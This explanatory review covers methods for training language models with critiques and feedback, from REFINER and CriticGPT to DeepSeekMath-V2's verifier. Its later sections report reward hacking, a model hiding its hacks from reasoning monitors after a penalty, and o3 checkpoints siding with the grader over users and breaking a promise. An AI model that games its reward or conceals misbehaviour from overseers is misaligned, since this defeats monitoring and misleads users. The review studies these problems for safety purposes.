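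A preliminary experiment tested which models could use a comment at all. Each test sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove up to three specified ones without changing anything else. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time, and two smaller ones about 1%. None of these models had been trained to use comments. REFINER's much smaller generator could use them after training, though only in a few fixed formats.

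Scheurer and colleagues used only the largest models to summarise Reddit posts. They commented on 100 summaries, sampled 20 revisions of each, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 revisions that a program picked. On 100 new posts, human evaluators preferred this model's summaries to those by the posts' own writers 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. In a direct comparison of the two models, evaluators preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, but the standard error was 5 points, so this could be chance.

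The evidence that the comments shaped the revisions is much stronger. Of the chosen revisions, 72% adopted at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% of revisions that the model wrote without seeing it. The experiment did not include a generator trained on revisions written without comments, so it did not measure how much the comments added to training.

### Human and model comments compared on code

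*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2023) applied the idea to programming and compared human comments with a model's. The generator was the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, and the problems were basic Python tasks from MBPP, selected because all 30 of the generator's attempts had failed. For each problem, a paid annotator chose a failed program, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and wrote a corrected version with as few changes as possible.

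A second copy of CodeGen-Mono then learned from 44 of these examples to correct a program using a comment. With human comments, it solved 78 of 128 other problems within 30 tries. The generator was next trained on those 78 corrected programs, with only the problem descriptions as input. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on 100 test problems after this and other kinds of training.

| Who wrote the comments | Who wrote the programs used for training | Correct (%) |
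|---|---|---|
| No comments | No further training | 26 |
| No comments | MBPP's own solutions | 22 |
| No comments | Human annotators | 33 |
| InstructGPT, one example in its prompt | InstructGPT | 19 |
| InstructGPT, two examples in its prompt | InstructGPT | 25 |
| Human annotators | Trained copy of the generator | 36 |

Human comments led to an accuracy 11 points higher than InstructGPT's best result, but the runs also differed in which model wrote the corrected programs. InstructGPT wrote them in its own runs, along with the comments, while a trained copy of the generator wrote them in the human run. Chen and colleagues suggest that a generator learns more easily from programs similar to its own. Consistent with this, training on MBPP's solutions lowered accuracy even though they were all correct. A fairer test would have had the same trained copy correct programs using InstructGPT's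 comments.

Chen and colleagues also read each human comment and kept only the correct ones, but they did not filter InstructGPT's comments this way. In samples of 50 from each source, the human comments addressed an average of 1.8 bugs and InstructGPT's 1.1. Of InstructGPT's comments, 14% found nothing to fix in a program that had failed, and 8% were irrelevant. The human sample contained neither kind, as expected after the filtering. But InstructGPT often corrected the program even when its comment was wrong, so it is unclear how much its poor comments mattered.

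InstructGPT is weak by current standards, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow. Several newer studies measure which comments people prefer, without training a generator on either kind. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), 61% of one group of computer science students preferred comments from a small language model, 24% preferred human comments and 15% preferred a larger model's. In another class, where the instructor had spent a long time tailoring comments to each student, all seven respondents preferred the instructor's. The effort behind the human comments may explain part of the difference between the groups.

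### Can a person replace REFINER's critic?

In the abstract of the REFINER paper, Paul and colleagues claim that people can replace the trained critic at test time. When describing the generator, they repeat that it can use feedback from a person and refer to their results, but they report no trial in which a person gave it feedback. They support the claim with the oracle critic's success on arithmetic. The only people in their experiments were the annotators who rated finished norms and actions.

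An oracle critic is an imperfect substitute for a person. Most adults could match its accuracy on a problem like Jack's pens, but they might write "Mary is giving him pens, so he ends up with more". A 220-million-parameter generator trained on sentences like "The operator in #0 is incorrect" might be unable to use this feedback. Having people choose from a set of templates would avoid the problem.

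A person would also have to be more accurate than the trained critic. Paul and colleagues checked 500 examples per task and found that the trained critic's feedback exactly matched the correct feedback in 69.5% of the arithmetic cases, so a careful person could probably do better. However, anyone who can name the wrong operator has nearly solved the problem. A human critic would be more useful where checking an answer is easier than writing one, or where the answer depends on what the person wants.

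Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about real people, because they gave human comments to CodeGen-Mono before any training. The model fixed 13.8% of the failed programs within ten tries when it received the right comment, but only 4.0% when the comment was about another program, so the content of the comments helped. The copy trained on the 44 examples fixed 47% within ten tries. It succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs, perhaps partly because those programs were harder to fix.

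This supports REFINER's general idea that a generator can use human comments and learn to use them better, but it doesn't show how a person would compare with a trained critic on the same drafts.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT

A person's comments can also help more widely if a critic learns from them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic at OpenAI to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Its critiques went to people judging code, not to a generator for revision.

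REFINER used rules to add errors to correct equations automatically, whereas OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then ranked their description of the bug alongside three critiques written by models. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict such rankings, then used PPO to train the critic, CriticGPT, to score well on the reward model.

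Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse than critics whose training included code with inserted bugs, possibly because contractors disagreed more about critiques when they didn't know which bug to look for.

For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques by themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the first provider's critique to the second's, without knowing the source of either. The programs contained natural bugs that an earlier rater had found.

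| Comparison | Preference for the first (%) |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8 |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7 |

All three preferences are well beyond chance, since the standard errors are only 2 to 3 points. People did even worse on inserted bugs, where evaluators preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of the bugs and people's limited knowledge of particular programming libraries. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. Their contractors represent the workforce OpenAI used, not the best available reviewers.

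CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones, though fewer than ChatGPT's. People working with CriticGPT produced fewer of these than CriticGPT alone but more than people working without it. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of people working without it. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mostly by filtering out false complaints.

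Longer critiques are more likely to catch a bug and also more likely to invent one. CriticGPT therefore produces 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length weight × number of passages criticised

A larger length weight favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a generator, because finding out would take a complete training run for each setting. REFINER's noise test suggests that false alarms could be harmful in a feedback loop.

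The preference rates also don't show whether CriticGPT's comments would lead to better revisions than a person's. Kim and colleagues found that a judge rated comments from larger critics more highly, but the revisions barely improved. In one direct test of usefulness, critiques from an early critic did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct.

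The results were better on ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of which was not code. CriticGPT reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may arise because contractors reviewed only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but picking out which answers to recheck is itself useful.

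### NVIDIA's critic and editor

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained two 70-billion-parameter models, a critic that comments on a generator's draft and an editor that uses the comments to revise it. The training data came from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five of them commented on each answer, in 2 to 10 sentences, without help from a language model, and the critic was trained to imitate these comments. Other annotators used the comments to revise a selection of the answers.

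After supervised fine-tuning alone, the editor model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments identified clear problems. The human editors had kept most of each draft, so the model could easily predict most of the target text by copying. Reinforcement learning stopped the model from returning these drafts unchanged.

The table compares combinations on two benchmarks that use model judges, the fairly easy AlpacaEval and the harder Arena Hard. The drafts, written by the generator Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, were the same for every combination.

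| Comments from | Revision by | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| The generator itself | The generator | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained critic | The generator | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Nobody | Editor trained without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained critic | Editor, supervised training only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained critic | Editor, with reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

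On the easy prompts, an editor that received no comments produced the best revisions. On the hard prompts, the editor that used comments scored 1.9 points higher than the one that did not. Each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The results compare a critic trained on human comments with an untrained model or no critic, so they don't show how close the trained critic came to the people who wrote those comments.

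The trained critic often described an answer without criticising it, so only about two in ten comments were useful. Wang and colleagues generated more comments and favoured those containing words such as "however" and "lack". Raising the number of useful comments from 2 to 16 increased the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. Also using up to eight drafts per prompt raised the score to 91.0. Picking the best of 16 drafts without feedback used a similar number of tokens and scored 88.5. A better model for choosing among the final answers raised the loop's score to 92.7.

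In a small test on 44 prompts, human annotators also preferred the system with feedback more often (16 times) than the generator alone (7 times), and rated the two about the same 21 times. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would still occur about 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also trained the generator on the loop's final answers, so that it no longer needed the critic or the editor. The Arena Hard score for its first attempts rose from 85.0 to 88.4. A reward model or similar selector had picked each training answer from several candidates, so the critic's comments may account for only part of the improvement.

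A critic can also learn from imperfect human comments. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on students' comments about programs. Although some of the students' comments were wrong, the trained model's comments were correct more often than those of the same model without this training but with a carefully designed prompt.

### What chatbot users say without prompting

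Users often correct a chatbot or ask again, which provides feedback at no extra cost. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took 300 real conversations and were left with 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found feedback in 77 of these, with 101 instances in total:

| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
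| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and gave a correction | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without a correction | 13 |
| Approved or thanked the model | 9 |

Fewer than a fifth of the feedback instances contained instructions for fixing the model's answer. Extracting feedback automatically was also difficult. A language model that searched the same conversations found 58% of the instances that human annotators had marked, and 43% of what it marked as feedback matched the human annotations.

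Don-Yehiya and colleagues then ran the extractor on a much larger collection and trained three models on 8,448 answers that users appeared to have approved. Depending on the model, a human rater preferred the trained version to the original in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained as chatbots, and almost any set of good conversations might have helped them, so the win rates alone don't show that the users' approval identified especially good answers.

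### Can models detect what users complain about?

In September 2026, the same three researchers published *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. In it, a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, resolved more problems when they revised answers with feedback than without it. For the natural cases, one language model found complaints in real conversations, and another kept the roughly 48% that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question.

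A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint. Corrected for chance, its agreement with human annotators was 0.81 out of 1 on synthetic cases but only 0.24 on real conversations, so its results for real conversations are less reliable.

In the synthetic cases, telling either model only that it was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Naming the problem without fixing it gave about two thirds of the benefit for Gemini 3 Flash and half for Qwen3-8B. Real users seldom supply a correction, so experiments that always include one probably overstate how much ordinary complaints help.

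The claim that models "can not detect" the signal comes from a second test, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the problem, a good judge should have preferred it. In such cases from real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% of the time for Qwen3-8B's. On synthetic cases, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%.

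They also tested whether a model misses the same problems when judging as when revising. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix that error without feedback, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. The researchers speculate that user feedback contains information missing from the models' weights, and that models therefore couldn't learn it by training on their own output or another model's.

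Another result makes a strong version of this claim doubtful. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by the inserted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time, so it could detect nearly all of these errors in isolation. It did worse on revisions that also differed in style and content. In a separate analysis, revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, so the judge may have favoured polish over correctness. For real conversations, the low agreement with annotators also means that some of the judge's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

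Across all the real conversations, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without feedback 55.4% of the time and those made with feedback 32.5% of the time, with the rest tied. Whatever the cause of this bias, a generator trained on this judge's preferences could learn to disregard its users' complaints.

### Cost, disagreement and simulated people

Detailed human comments are expensive and slow to write. Chen and colleagues paid an average of $23 for each comment and corrected program, which together took 27 minutes. At that speed, a person would need 3,600 hours to write the 8,000 critiques that Kim and colleagues' critic produced in one round of training. By then the comments could be out of date, as a frozen critic's can be.

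People also disagree about what deserves criticism. Wang and colleagues kept the three comments whose writers agreed most about an answer's overall helpfulness, because they found that outliers tended to be mistaken. This makes a critic's training data more consistent, but the outlier may be the only person who noticed a real error. CriticGPT found serious problems in answers that raters had marked "flawless". A known bug or a test can settle such a disagreement in programming, but annotators of creative writing may have different tastes, and a critic trained on the majority view may not suit a particular user.

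To avoid these costs, researchers often use a larger model in place of a person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by Song and colleagues, does this in its synthetic half, where Gemini 3 Flash inserted an error into each answer and then wrote complaints in the style of a hurried user typing on a phone. Because it had inserted the errors itself, it was an oracle critic imitating a user. Gemini 3 Flash was also the larger of the two models that revised the answers, so it was correcting errors it had made up.

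A larger model isn't always the better critic. On REFINER's logic task, Paul and colleagues found that the small trained critic gave exactly the right feedback 95.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for GPT-3.5. The test required particular wording, which favoured the trained critic, but the difference is large.

Models may also give different advice from people. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people were more likely to find nothing wrong with a story or to comment on grammar and coherence, while models more often commented on style or suggested adding and removing material. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), human feedback writers gave language learners a hint instead of a correction 41% of the time. Two of the automatic systems did so at most 3% of the time, but a third, which filled in templates, did so 40% of the time. A simulated person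 may therefore need explicit instructions about when to hint, correct or leave a text alone.

Automatic feedback is easiest to justify where correctness doesn't depend on the user, as in mathematics. DeepSeek, for example, eventually replaced experts' labels with automatic ones for DeepSeekMath-V2's proof checker. Automatic feedback is harder to justify for personal preferences. One user in the real conversations asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned that it should be vegan, which no critic, however large, could have known from the request. The researchers excluded such complaints because they don't apply to everyone, so their results leave out the feedback that most clearly has to come from the user.

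## Reports from large training runs

Most controlled experiments on critics use models small enough to train several times, with a different part of the design removed each time. Repeating a run that produces a leading model costs far more. Developers' reports on such runs can show that a design works at scale and describe what went wrong, but they usually can't show how much each part contributed.

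### How DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned to score proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes in detail a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and checks them itself. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so training can't use a simple oracle critic. Rewarding correct final answers on other problems doesn't help much, because a model can reach a right answer through faulty logic. Shao and colleagues found that models trained that way often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws.

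The verifier is a model trained as both a critic and a judge. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and then scores the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

The training problems were 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, using GRPO, with

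reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the verifier earned 0.5.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

This reward depends only on the score, not on the list of faults. Suppose a proof omits one case and an expert gives it 0.5. A verifier that identifies the missing case and gives 0.5 earns the full reward, but so does one that gives 0.5 after objecting to a correct step. The invented fault would matter little if the verifier were used only for scoring, but in a feedback loop it would lead the generator to rework a correct step while the case was still missing.

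DeepSeek first rewarded its verifier for its verdicts, then needed a second reward for its comments. Xi and colleagues had earlier faced the reverse problem and needed a separate reward for their critics' verdicts.

Shao and colleagues asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give such ratings, and changed the verifier's reward to

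reward = format × closeness of the score × quality of the criticism

Because the terms are multiplied together, an analysis whose criticism is rated 0 for quality now receives no reward, even if its score is exactly right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured this improvement, which makes the figure less convincing. Some of the rise could come from criticisms that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more accurate, and only new expert ratings could rule that out. The unchanged score accuracy does confirm that a verdict and the reasons for it can improve separately, as the steps and answers did in REFINER's logic task.

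The meta-verifier's task is easier than the verifier's, since confirming a reported fault takes less skill than finding it. Shao and colleagues also found that models needed fewer examples to learn the meta-verifier's task. They trained the improved verifier on both tasks, so one model could criticise proofs and check criticisms.

### Rewarding the generator for admitting faults

The verifier's score was the generator's reward. The trained generator could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but when it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws.

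Shao and colleagues therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of it in the verifier's format with a score at the end, and receives

reward = format × (0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The self-assessment term multiplies two numbers: how close the generator's score is to the verifier's, and the written analysis's rating from meta-verification. The table gives the largest possible reward in six cases, assuming the analysis is rated perfect.

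| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model earns 0.24 for a failed proof if it admits the failure, and nothing if it hides it. The reward weights also ensure that admitting failure never earns as much as solving the problem, since a correct proof that the model badly misjudges still earns more than a failed proof that it assesses perfectly.

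The second row is the weak spot. The formula compares the generator's score with the verifier's, which may be wrong, so the reward encourages honesty only about faults that the verifier can find. If a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, a generator that reports the flaw earns at most 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect can earn 1.

### Harder proofs and automatic labels

In each round, DeepSeek first trained the verifier, then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. DeepSeek then used fine-tuning to combine both abilities in one model, and the next round's verifier started from that model.

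As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. Proofs whose errors the verifier might miss in a single reading were the most useful new examples for training it, but somebody had to label them. Experts did so at first, with several of the verifier's analyses to help them. Shao and colleagues later automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that criticism several times, and a majority must confirm it.
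3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives a 1.
5. In unclear cases, the proof goes to an expert or out of the data.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels completely replaced expert labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

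Repeated analyses produce better labels than a single reading. If the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle error each time, 20 independent analyses have an 88% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if the verifier can't recognise some kind of error at all, no number of analyses will catch it, and the faulty proof enters the training data with a full score. The next verifier would then learn that such proofs are correct, and the generator would get full reward for writing more of them. The experts' earlier scores were an outside check against this, though they covered the easier proofs of earlier rounds.

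### What DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved

For the hardest problems, the finished model ran a large search. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults, and wrote one revision for every pair, or 512 revisions per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

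The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. It solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. Mathematicians graded the selected proofs, so these scores do not depend on the verifier's output. Work on AI mathematics has since moved beyond competitions to open research problems.

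Shao and colleagues studied repeated refinement separately, on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad. The generator wrote a proof with a self-assessment, then read both and tried again, until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit of up to eight attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. Across 32 separate sequences per problem, the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above the average, so its self-assessments helped predict the verifier's scores.

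This evidence is weaker than the competition results. The final verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to earn high scores from a verifier of the same lineage. Shao and colleagues also did not compare eight attempts in sequence with eight fresh ones. Each attempt was limited to 128,000 tokens, which was often too short for a full proof of an olympiad problem, so part of the gain may come from having more tokens to work with.

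The report includes no runs that omit the meta-verifier, remove the 0.24 weight on self-assessment, or freeze the verifier after the first round. The Putnam score shows that the combination can produce excellent proofs, but a simpler system might have done as well with the same base model and an equally large search.

### Kimi K2 and tasks without checkable answers

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, also wanted to use reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing research reports, which lack the agreed standards of correctness that proofs have. On these tasks, its 2025 model Kimi K2 acts as its own critic. According to the Kimi website, the critic gives feedback based on rubrics, or lists of marking criteria. It is closer to a judge, because it ranks answers instead of advising on them.

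According to *Kimi K2*, a reader's notes on the technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on public and in-house data about which answers people prefer. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to a request, then compared them in pairs against several sets of criteria, some written by human annotators. K2 had some freedom in how much weight to give each criterion.

The critic keeps learning while the generator trains. The model also attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and competition programming, and the results update the critic. The critic's judgements of essays therefore depend partly on what it learned from these tasks.

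This should stop the critic from falling behind the generator, and it gives the critic a source of correction that the model's own judgements cannot distort. But the correction comes from programming tasks, and the critic's judgements affect writing tasks. Practice with programs might lead a critic to check more carefully whether factual claims are true and whether an answer follows its instructions. It is less likely to teach the critic to recognise a dull report. Freezing the critic during a run and then having people rate the writing would show how far the skill carries over.

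### What happened when a penalty reached the written reasoning

When a generator is rewarded for a judge's approval, it can earn that reward by doing the task better or by learning what the judge scores highly. DeepSeek made the second route unusually explicit by putting the marking scheme in the generator's prompt. Shao and colleagues say they wanted the model to know its reward function and maximise it through deliberate reasoning. This works well if only valid proofs get high marks, and the experts' grading suggests that this was mostly true for the selected competition proofs.

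Google reported a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the two routes separated. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

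The model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures allow a rough estimate if the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as their visible signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. By the end there would be 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing fewer words about hacking, and very little from it mentioning fewer hacks.

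In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop talking about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, which ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

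OpenAI had already warned that training directly on written reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Withholding the reasoning from the judge may not prevent this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper presented in 2026, found that a model rewarded only for safe-looking answers can learn to make its reasoning look safe too.

Under DeepSeek's reward for self-assessment, the generator scores higher by reporting any of its faults that the verifier can detect, whereas Google's penalty let a model score higher by not mentioning its faults.

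### Testing whether a model follows its grader

If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task, so the result of training usually can't show which aim a model has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two aims by changing what a model believes about its grader.

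They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader favours a certain behaviour and the users or developers favour the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

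gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. If a model uses comprehensions 70% of the time when it believes that the grader likes them and users don't, and 30% when it believes the reverse, the gap is 40 points. For most of their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this gap, which still registers changes when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

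Setting the two parties against each other helps show which one a model is trying to please. In early trials with one party at a time, models told that one authority liked comprehensions concluded that the others must like them too, so a model that wrote comprehensions for the grader's sake looked the same as one trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified that party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each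 other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little. Better absorption of the documents by later versions therefore probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

The clearest example involved honesty. The model had made a supervisor a promise that it could keep only by leaving a coding task unfinished. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

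| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was highly honest when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. Testing it only under that condition would have made it look more trustworthy than the early version.

These percentages come from versions without safety training that held beliefs the researchers had planted, so they don't predict how often the released o3 lies. The documents also affected behaviour in ways unrelated to the grader. Both sets made the early version keep its promise much more often than before, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The comparison between the two conditions is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

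Reading a model's reasoning would not have revealed all of this. In other tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues add that the usual fix, training on more varied tasks, may not work. A model that predicts its grader correctly also earns full reward on the new tasks, so training on them does not correct its reward-seeking.

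### Why REFINER's generator had less to gain from pleasing its critic

REFINER's critic only gave the generator advice. The training target was always the correct equation, so the critic's approval was not rewarded. In Google's and OpenAI's runs, the graders determined the reward, so training made whatever they scored highly more likely, whether or not the developers wanted it.

The feedback also concerned a different kind of text, an equation that determines the answer. To address a correct complaint about the operator in the Jack's pens problem, the generator has to change the operator, not just reword the subtraction, and that changes the answer from 5 to 11. In Google's run, the model could remove mentions of a shortcut from its reasoning and still take the shortcut. REFINER's logic task falls in between, because the model writes its own conclusion and can improve a step without improving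 the answer.

A small change to REFINER would remove most of this protection. If the generator were trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded whenever the trained critic returned "No hint", it could earn rewards for the wrong equations that the critic tends to accept.
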